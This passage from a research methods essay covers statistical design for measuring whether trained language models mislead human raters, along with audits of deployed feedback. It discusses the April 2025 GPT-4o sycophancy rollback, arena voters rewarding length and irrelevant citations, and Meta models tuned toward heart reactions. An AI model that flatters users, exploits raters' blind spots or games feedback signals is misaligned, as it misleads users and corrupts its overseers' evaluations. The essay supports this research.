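where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The first factor is then 7.85, so

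n = 7.85 × (0.242 + 0.228) / 0.24² = 64

Detecting a rise to 51% takes 386 wrong outputs per model. This effect is less than half as large but takes six times as many outputs to detect, because n is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Correct outputs don't count towards n because they carry no information about the false positive rate, but a study still needs them to measure sensitivity.

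The formula assumes that all verdicts are independent, which they aren't if one person gives several. A lenient rater who judges 14 wrong outputs will approve many of them, so these verdicts reveal less than 14 verdicts from different people. The design effect is the factor by which this raises the number of outputs needed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of wrong outputs that each rater judges, and ρ is the within-rater correlation, the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from lasting differences between raters. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' own false positive rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. With 14 wrong outputs per rater, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.05 = 1.65, which raises the number of wrong outputs needed per model from 386 to 637. If 30% of outputs are wrong, researchers need about 2,100 outputs per model to find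 that many.

| False positive rate after training (41% before) | Wrong outputs per model, independent verdicts | With a design effect of 1.65 | All outputs per model, if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 64 | 106 | 350 |
| 60% | 105 | 173 | 580 |
| 55% | 196 | 323 | 1,080 |
| 51% | 386 | 637 | 2,100 |

The last row requires about 91 raters, if each judges 14 wrong outputs from one of the two models. With an answer key, researchers can pick out the wrong outputs from the 2,100 per model and show raters only those plus a similar number of right ones, although raters will then see errors more often than in ordinary work. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models get wrong further raises the number of questions needed. If only 20% of questions qualify, getting 637 shared errors requires about 3,200 questions. Correcting for label errors adds uncertainty, so these numbers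 are minimums.

### What happens when a study is too small

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 117 comparisons based on human ratings in language research, taken from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of the comparisons, raters judged 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. In simulations that matched the variation in most of the large sets of ratings they examined, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the difference was at least about a fifth of the rating scale. The papers did not report the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, or the total number of raters for 28%.

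A small study that finds an effect will probably exaggerate it. Suppose the true rise is from 41% to 51%, but researchers collect only 64 independent verdicts per model. They have about a 21% chance of a significant result. The measured rise must be at least 17 points to be significant, so any significant rise will overstate the true one by more than 70%. If journals publish only the significant studies, readers will conclude that training makes models far more misleading than it does.

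### Treating raters and questions as samples

Researchers usually want their result to hold for other raters and other questions, so the analysis must account for random variation in which raters and questions were chosen.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often a standard significance test gives false positives when it treats ratings from the same person as independent. They had 60 people from Prolific rate summaries, estimated how much the people and the documents varied, and used those estimates to simulate studies in which all the summarising systems were equally good. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three people rated everything, the test found a significant difference in about 40% of the studies, compared with the intended 5%. When the ratings were spread across 60 people, the rate was still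 about 8%.

One remedy is to calculate a single number for each rater, such as the difference between that rater's false positive rates on the two models, and test whether the average differs from zero. This takes account of differences between raters but treats the questions as fixed. The other remedy is a mixed-effects model, which allows for both:

log-odds of approval = β₀ + β₁T + (a + bT) + (c + dT)

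T is 0 for a wrong output produced before training and 1 for a wrong output produced after it. The average effect of training is β₁. Each rater has a leniency a, each question has a difficulty c, and the effect of training varies by rater (b) and by question (d). Statisticians call a, b, c and d random effects because the model treats these raters and questions as random draws from larger populations.

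Analysts often leave out b and d, which can make a result look more certain than it is. In the study of research guidance by Recchia and colleagues, for example, one test used a single number per participant, the increase in the log-odds that the participant gave to the right answer. People with the guidance gained 0.17 less than people without it, which was not significant (p = 0.09). A mixed model of the same study estimated the difference at 0.16, but with p = 0.010. The p-value was probably lower because the model let participants differ in their overall level but not in how much they gained.

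Mixed models with many terms can also fail to produce a usable solution. This sometimes happened in an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, who therefore reported simpler versions as well. With only ten raters, a mixed model can barely estimate how much raters vary, so the test with one number per rater is easier to defend.

### Paired designs

If both versions answer the same questions, some of the variation cancels out. A question with a tempting wrong answer raises approval for both versions, so it adds little noise to the difference between them. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard way to compare two models on the same items, uses only the pairs with different verdicts. If raters approved only the trained model's wrong output on b questions and only the starting model's on c questions, the test statistic is

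χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Let d be the share of questions with different verdicts and δ the change in the false positive rate. The number of questions needed is then roughly

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

For a rise from 41% to 51%, verdicts would differ on about 50% of questions if they were unrelated, and the formula gives 386 questions, as before. If they differ on only 35%, it gives 267. A pilot study can estimate d, the share of questions on which the verdicts differ.

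Having each rater judge both models also reduces the number of outputs needed. The design effect of 1.65 applies when each rater judges only one model. If each rater instead judges seven wrong outputs from each model, and is equally lenient with both, the leniency cancels out and the design effect falls to 0.95. About 370 wrong outputs per model are then enough, even without the gain from pairing questions. If only half of the variation between raters is common to both models, the design effect is about 1.13. McNemar's test does not account for raters, so the final analysis should use a mixed model or one number per rater.

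### More questions or more ratings per question

Collecting more ratings of the same outputs soon stops helping, for the same reason that collecting more verdicts from the same rater does. An error that fools the first five raters will probably fool the sixth. Suppose a study has 100 wrong outputs from a model, and the correlation between different raters' verdicts on the same output is 0.3.

| Ratings per output | Total ratings | Equivalent number of independent ratings |
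|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 188 |
| 5 | 500 | 227 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 333 |

One rating each of 300 different outputs would be more useful than a thousand ratings of 100 outputs, because questions can vary much more than people. In the mixed model from Recchia and colleagues, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants.

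Two studies of text evaluation support rating more documents over collecting more ratings per document. Steen and Markert found that, for the same total number of judgements, giving each person a separate set of documents always gave more statistical power than having several people judge the same ones. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each.

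Research from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology seems to support the opposite conclusion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of two models using different numbers of items and ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the cheapest adequate design almost always had more than ten ratings per item.

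The disagreement comes mostly from what the studies measure. The Google work concerns subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic, where the raters' own answers are the standard. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that more items are generally better for testing whether a model matches the majority vote, while more raters per item are needed to capture the range of opinion. In a study of exploitation, the standard comes from an answer key or experts, and the main result is an average over wrong outputs. That favours rating more outputs once each.

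The exception is when wrong outputs are expensive to find. If finding one costs C and a rating costs c, the most economical number of ratings per output is

K = √[(C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

where ρ is now the correlation between ratings of the same output. If experts charge enough that each confirmed wrong output costs $60, a rating costs $3 and ρ is 0.3, K is about seven. With an answer key, C is close to zero and one rating is best. Several ratings per output are also necessary if researchers want to know which particular errors fool most people.

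Budgets should also account for the fact that each rater judges many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When their simulation kept each batch of comments and raters together, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For some other measures, it only doubled. They tested a few fixed budgets, none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the fivefold increase is approximate. The best number of ratings per comment also varied by measure, from one for accuracy to 40 for a measure that compares the distribution of raters' answers with the distribution a model predicts.

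### Studies of preference

When raters choose the better of two outputs, the effect is the margin δ by which the win rate differs from 50%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the approximation

n = 2.63 / δ²

for 90% power at the 5% level. A model that wins 56% of comparisons has a margin of 0.06 and needs about 731 judgements. With 80% power the constant is 1.96 and the number falls to about 545. These are best cases, because the formula leaves out ties and assumes independent judgements.

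Many real comparisons are this close. Among pairs of models with at least 200 judgements on Chatbot Arena, Lee found that 17.6% had a margin of 0.10 or less. Selecting prompts carefully seldom helps, because in most comparisons no small group of prompts accounts for most of the difference. Selection is more useful in studies of exploitation, where researchers can use the answer key to identify the outputs that can reveal a change in the false positive rate.

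Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, but this is risky because the estimate is imprecise. If 50 judgements give a win rate of 56%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. The true margin could be 0.02, which would require about 6,600 judgements, or 0.10, which would require 263. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter in practice and use the pilot to estimate how much raters and questions vary.

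### Planning by simulation

Formulas become awkward when raters judge unequal numbers of outputs or the analysis uses a mixed model. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the study instead:

1. Assume an effect of training and an amount of variation between raters and between questions.
2. Generate artificial verdicts for the planned design.
3. Run the planned test on them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the test finds a significant effect in the right direction.

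Power is the share of simulated runs in which the test detects the effect. Researchers should repeat the simulation with several sets of assumptions, since they never know the true ones. They should also run it with no effect. If the test is significant in far more than 5% of those runs, the analysis is wrong.

Recchia and colleagues wanted their main experiment to detect an improvement of four questions out of the 48 each participant would answer, or about 8 percentage points. In their simulation, 106 participants, split between two groups, gave 90% power with a two-sided t-test on the number of right answers. The standard formula gives the same sample size if participants' scores have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 4 and 6 points, so the experiment could have detected a difference of about 3 points with the same power.

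### How certain the result of Wen and colleagues is

Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rates before and after training, which avoids the mistake of treating one person's verdicts as independent. The comparison gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. However, it covers the overall error rate rather than the false positive rate, and it does not account for chance in the choice of questions.

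With ten raters, the programming result is imprecise. If the average rise per rater was close to the overall rise of 14.4 points, a p-value of 0.049 implies a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 29 points. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the error rate rose for nine of the ten raters. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

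The false positive rates were measured on about 100 questions per task that both versions got wrong. If each question received one independent verdict per version, the 24.1-point rise in the reading task with the task-specific reward would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 38 points, and the 18.3-point rise in programming would have one of roughly 5 to 32. Both intervals exclude zero, but a study of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a ten-point rise.

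### One training run is a sample of one

All these calculations apply to one trained model. If researchers repeated the training with the same data and reward, they would get a somewhat different model, because chance affects the order of the examples and the outputs the model tries. Some runs may lead to a trick that fools people while others don't. Pandita, Welty and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of 901 people were unsure or unaware of the sources of such variation in their models.

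More ratings can't remove this uncertainty. Suppose that false positive rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. The rating study planned above would measure the rise for one trained model with a standard error of about 3.6 points. As an estimate of what the training method does in general, the standard error is

√(8² / number of runs + 3.6²)

which is 8.8 points for one run. Dividing the same number of ratings among four trained models reduces it to 5.4 points, at the price of three more training runs but no more ratings.

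Researchers with a single run also can't estimate how much runs vary, so they can't calculate this error. Two or three runs give a poor estimate. With a standard deviation of 8 points between runs and no other uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±20 points for three runs and ±10 for five.

Wen and colleagues describe one trained model for each reward. Their ratings support the claim that these particular models misled people more than the starting models did. The evidence that this kind of training tends to produce such models comes from three trained models. All three changed in the same direction, which is some replication, but the two reading models shared a starting model and the same faults in the training code.

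Each repeated run should redo every step that chance affects, including the preparatory training and the reward model training. If that is too expensive, researchers can train several models, compare their correctness and reward automatically, and have people rate fewer outputs from each. Rating only the model with the most striking results would exaggerate the effect, as small studies do.

### Fixing the plan in advance

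Preregistration means publishing a dated plan for a study before collecting data. For a study of exploitation, the plan should state the main outcome, the smallest effect of interest, the numbers of training runs, raters and questions, the rules for excluding raters, and the exact analysis. It should also name a simpler analysis to use if the first one fails, as Recchia and colleagues did for their main experiment.

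#### Multiple outcomes

A study can measure approval, overall errors, false positives, sensitivity and confidence, each for several tasks and groups of raters. If training has no effect, three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and ten have a 40% chance. The simplest way to avoid this is to name one main outcome. If researchers want to claim success when any one of k outcomes is significant, they can test each at 5%/k. If the claim requires every outcome to be significant, they need no correction, but power falls, because two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time.

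Recchia and colleagues cut their hypotheses from eight in their first experiment to three in the second, partly to reduce false positives. The guidance had no significant effect in any of the three main tests (p = 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09). In the first wave of participants alone, it had a significant harmful effect in all three (p = 0.018 to 0.029). The preregistered plan made the results from the combined waves the main ones, and the paper labels the separate analysis of each wave exploratory. Without such a plan, the researchers could have presented the first-wave result as their main finding, and readers could not have known that they chose it after seeing the data.

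#### Stopping rules

Researchers who check results as verdicts come in and stop once p falls below 0.05 will report too many false effects. Five equally spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. The plan should either fix the final number of verdicts or allow a set number of checks with a stricter threshold. For five checks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

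Replacing people who drop out does no harm if the target sample size stays the same. Recchia and colleagues planned waves of 70 and 36 participants, but only 67 finished the first, so 39 took part in the second to keep the total at 106. Halfway through, researchers can also check how much raters vary and adjust the target, provided they don't look at the difference between the models.

### Supporting a claim of no effect

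A non-significant result gives a developer only weak evidence that training did not make a model more misleading, because a small study will often miss a real effect. Lee makes the same point about preference comparisons, where an inconclusive result may mean only that the budget was too small.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that a change is large enough to matter, so researchers need evidence to conclude that it isn't. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the largest change they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the change is significantly smaller than the margin in both directions. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

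Suppose the equivalence margin is 5 points and the false positive rate rises by 1 point, with a standard error of 3.6. The 90% confidence interval runs from −5 to +7 points. The rise is not significant, but the interval extends beyond the margin, so the study was too small to establish either a difference or equivalence.

Such claims need large studies. If the false positive rate is 41% both before and after training, the number of wrong outputs per model needed for 80% power is

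n = 8.57 × 2 × 0.41 × 0.59 / margin²

This gives about 415 for a 10-point margin and about 1,660 for a 5-point margin, before adjusting for the design effect. If researchers need to rule out only a rise, about 1,200 are enough for the 5-point margin.

The experiment on research guidance produced an informative null result. The 90% confidence interval for the guidance's effect on accuracy, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is roughly −3 to +1 percentage points. This rules out the 8-point improvement the study was designed to detect, at least for these 48 questions. A lack of significance alone would not justify that conclusion.

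Researchers need to justify the equivalence margin by its consequences, such as how many more wrong answers users would accept in a month. They need to choose it before seeing the results, because afterward they can always find a margin wide enough to show equivalence. The result of a test on a single trained model applies only to that model, since another run of the same training might have produced a more misleading one.

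## Auditing feedback from deployed systems

An audit looks for signs of exploitation in the ratings that users of a popular chatbot already give, such as thumbs-up clicks, heart reactions and votes between two answers. Researchers do not have to pay for each rating, as they do in a controlled study, and they can examine real users and far more conversations than in a laboratory. But nobody assigned the users, questions or model versions at random, so most patterns have several possible causes.

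### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update because it flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trained the update with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version three days later.

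Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which compare users of a new version with users of the old one, people also seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI followed the user signals and later called this the wrong decision.

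Good ratings could not have settled the matter. OpenAI needed to know whether the answers that users liked deserved their approval.

The GPT‑4o case suggests exploitation but doesn't isolate the cause. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, OpenAI said that several changes, including some to memory, may have combined to weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, or reports how many of the approved answers were wrong.

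### Steps of an audit

Auditors start by drawing random samples of answers from each model version. Experts re-grade them without seeing the users' ratings or the version, as they would in a controlled study. Because few answers receive a rating, auditors should sample approved answers separately from answers in general. The approval rate of wrong answers is then

approval rate of wrong answers = (share of approved answers that are wrong × overall approval rate) / share of all answers that are wrong

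Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 1% of answers before an update and 1.3% after, and experts find 10% of all answers wrong both times. Among answers with a thumbs-up, 8% are wrong before the update and 20% after. The thumbs-up rate for wrong answers therefore rises from 0.8% to 2.6%, while the rate for right answers rises only from about 1.0% to 1.2%. A few hundred expert grades per sample can reveal a change this large, even if the product gives millions of answers.

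Language models could do the re-grading more cheaply, but they miss faults that users notice. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected written complaints from real conversations and had models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. When only the revision based on the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it 34% to 54% of the time, depending on which model revised the answers. A model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check on these conversations (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much higher (0.81) on answers that the researchers had damaged on purpose, where the judge chose the fixed answer 54.6% of the time when the stronger model had revised it.

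The next step is to model approval as a function of correctness and surface features:

log-odds of approval = a + bC + cS + V(d + eC + fS)

C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, S is a surface feature such as length, and V is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. The coefficient b measures how strongly approval followed correctness in the old version, and e measures how much that relationship changed in the new one. In a hypothetical example, approval among rated answers rises from 80% to 82% for right answers and from 50% to 65% for wrong ones. If S is left out of the model, the odds of approval were 4 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones before the update and are about 2.5 times as high after it, so e is −0.49. With more than two versions, auditors can check whether approval follows correctness less closely as the developer gives user feedback more weight.

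Auditors should fit the model both with and without S. If training raised approval of wrong answers by making them longer, controlling for length would remove the effect the audit is meant to detect.

### Style and citations in arena votes

Outsiders rarely see a company's feedback, so most public audits use votes from Chatbot Arena. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the two answers' differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to this calculation. They measured the difference in length as

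(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 40 tokens against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. Length had the largest effect of the four. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena, the organisation behind the site, later added emojis and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

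Longer answers may be better, for instance because they include the reasoning, so these results don't show that voters were fooled. Li and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed to tell whether voters were fooled or the longer answers were better.

*Search Arena* (2025) comes closer to measuring exploitation because it checks whether cited sources support the claims attached to them. Irrelevant citations attracted almost as many votes as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while contradicting citations had no significant effect. For some of the irrelevant citations, the model had made up a connection between the source and the claim.

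This weakness doesn't appear everywhere. In *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers about scientific literature, users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations in total and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. Auditors therefore can't assume that voters on different sites share the same weaknesses.

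#### Developers who train for the votes

Developers can also tune models to an arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that publishes only its best score benefits from luck as well as from matching voters' preferences. Arena replies that the advantage is small, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in. The paper has several coauthors at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

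Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions. The copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but it scored slightly lower on the MMLU exam questions, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. Arena objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided these comparisons. Even with human voters, the result would not show exploitation, because the model may have become better at the kind of question Arena's users ask.

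### Finding out what preference data rewards

Auditors who test only the features they think of, such as length and emojis, will miss others. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to find more. A language model proposes principles that might explain people's choices, and software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The method then tests the remaining principles and keeps those that best help a model reproduce the original choices.

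Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, build on this method and measure how strongly votes go with a trait:

strength = κ × relevance

Here κ is Cohen's kappa between people's votes and an AI annotator's judgement of which answer shows more of the trait, and relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of it. In Arena data, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11, confidence 0.10 and admitting uncertainty −0.05. In another dataset, MultiPref, length had strengths of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert ratings and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert ratings. Findeis and colleagues stress that these are correlations and do not show what annotators meant to reward.

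*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. A language model describes each feature, and a regression estimates its effect on the win rate, controlling for length. In Arena data, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and voters chose the unsafe alternative. Reversing the 1,000 votes that showed this pattern most strongly raised the score of a reward model trained on the data from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where chance is 25%.

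Those voters presumably got what they asked for, so training on their votes could make a model less safe without anyone being fooled, which is a different problem from rater exploitation. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their analysis can't show whether people approve of wrong answers.

#### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined whether people reward agreement when they shouldn't. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority label of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers'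 choices, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. An audit that didn't separate valid from invalid claims would have counted this preference as sycophancy and missed the invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly. The three datasets differ in their users, questions and instructions, so the table can't show which of these differences explains the contrast between them.

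### Features that merely accompany quality

Feedback can favor a feature that nobody wants or is fooled by. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a model whose better answers also tended to contain an unrelated bias. An AI judge compared pairs of the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer had the bias in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 0.1%. When people did the same task, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

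When the judge compared answers that were otherwise similar, it chose the one without the bias 79.4% of the time. But a vote records only which answer won, not why, so a reward model trained on the votes learned to favour the bias along with the quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of biased answers from 19% to nearly 100%. When Hahm and colleagues made the biased answers about as good as the others in a further test, best-of-N selection no longer amplified the bias.

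The researchers deliberately linked the bias to quality, and they say it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces such links. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness of every regression on votes. An auditor who saw only these pairs would find that the bias strongly predicted winning, and might conclude that raters wanted it or were fooled by it.

Movva and colleagues found a possible natural example in the Community Alignment dataset, where answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these preferences could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

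Auditors can test a suspicious feature by adding it to some logged answers or removing it from others, keeping the content the same, and asking blinded raters to judge the original and edited versions. If adding the feature raises approval of wrong answers, raters are vulnerable to it. If approval stays the same, the feature probably accompanied something else that raters valued. Training may amplify the feature in either case, so auditors should also track how common it becomes.

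### Ratings that nobody gave

Most users never rate anything. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, known as a Love Reaction. The hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a chat warmly, so a model trained on them learns mostly about these situations.

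A user's decision to vote can also depend on whether they noticed an error. Suppose that a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers and users believe 6,000 of them. If users click thumbs-up on 1% of the answers they believe and thumbs-down on 5% of the rest, the log contains 60 approvals and 200 complaints. The approval rate among votes is 23%, although users believed 60% of the wrong answers. If a redesigned button raises the share of believed answers that get a thumbs-up to 3%, the approval rate rises to 47%, even though neither the model nor the users' judgement has changed.

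Giving more weight to topics that people seldom rate corrects for differences between topics, but not for differences between users who rate and users who don't, because the log doesn't record what silent users thought. A better remedy is to ask a random sample of users about randomly chosen answers and get as many of them as possible to reply. Even with complete ratings, an average can hide a small group of vulnerable users, as the experiments with simulated therapy conversations showed.

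### Changing users and questions

A trend in approval across model versions may reflect a change in who uses the product. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Russian prompts on Chatbot Arena rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Auditors can calculate approval separately for each language and topic, then weight the results by the same mix of languages and topics for every version. This corrects only for differences they can measure, and only if each version received enough questions of each kind. Many pairs of models on Arena are so close that distinguishing them takes hundreds of votes, even before auditors divide the data.

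In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and a separate set of user feedback, for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so received thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

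The researchers don't attribute the rise to these models. Different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. If Anthropic had kept an earlier model running for a random group of users throughout the year, a rise in that group too would have suggested that users or their questions had changed.

### Comparing ratings with later outcomes

An immediate rating can't reflect what the user learns later. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent personal messages drafted by the assistant and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If those users had given the draft a thumbs-up, it would have counted as a success. Auditors can check the logs for later outcomes, such as whether a customer returned the product, a support case was reopened or a programmer had to undo the change.

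User retention is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Han and colleagues found that new users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This makes hearts a plausible sign of satisfaction but not of accuracy, because flattery may also bring people back. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight has the same limitation unless the company also checks whether the answers are accurate.

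#### Privacy and access

To find out how a conversation affected a user after they rated it, researchers need to link it to the user's later conversations, which privacy rules may forbid. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that automatically analyses and summarises groups of conversations so that researchers needn't read users' messages. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single transcripts, so they could see regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation.

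Companies decide what outsiders learn about feedback from their systems. Han and colleagues, who worked at Meta, removed the numbers from a chart that compares predicted and actual rates of heart reactions. Singh and colleagues report that developers with models on Chatbot Arena receive all the prompts sent to those models if they host them themselves, while other developers may have to request access to 20% of the data on theirs. Public collections can partly make up for this missing data. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people question two anonymous models, react to individual messages and vote on the whole conversation. For private logs, a company could let outside auditors choose the sample and write the analysis, then run the analysis on its own computers and release only the totals.

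### Turning an audit into an experiment

Companies already release many updates to some users before others. If they choose the early users at random, both versions get the same mix of people and questions in the same weeks, and most of the rival explanations above no longer apply.

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to one of them. Compared with the model trained without this reward, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one raised it by 28%. Because users were assigned at random, these increases can be attributed to the reward. Reward-model scores for helpfulness and safety fell, the tone became more "bubbly", and over-optimised models repeatedly ended with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". These results are consistent with exploitation, but we can't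 tell from hearts and automatic scores how many of the extra hearts went to worse answers. Experts could measure this by blindly grading answers from each group, both with and without hearts.

Rare ratings require very large groups. Detecting a rise in the rating rate from 0.1% to 0.11% with 80% power takes about 1.6 million answers per version, even if every answer is treated as independent. If 10% of answers are wrong, detecting the same rise among wrong answers alone takes about 16 million answers per version. Asking a random sample of users for a verdict reduces these numbers considerably. Companies should assign each user, rather than each message, to a version, because an assistant with memory can carry the effects of one version into the next conversation.

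A company that can't randomise individual users can release an update to different regions at different times, in a random order. The invented figures below show how often users who were asked for a verdict approved wrong answers.

| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that receive the update in week 3 | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Regions that still have the old version | 38% | 44% | +6 points |

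Approval rose by 6 points even in the regions without the update, perhaps because of a new rating button or a change in the questions. The estimated effect of the update is therefore 15 − 6 = 9 points. This assumes that, without the update, approval would have changed by the same amount in both groups of regions. Auditors can check this assumption against earlier weeks. The company randomly assigned regions rather than individual ratings, so a comparison of four regions remains uncertain however many people submit ratings.

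Each stage of a rollout also needs to last long enough to compare users who have the update with users who don't. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update to everyone within about two days, which left little time for this. Withdrawing an update provides another comparison, since approval of wrong answers should fall again if the update had raised it. After a public controversy, however, users may rate flattering answers more harshly because they have read about the controversy.
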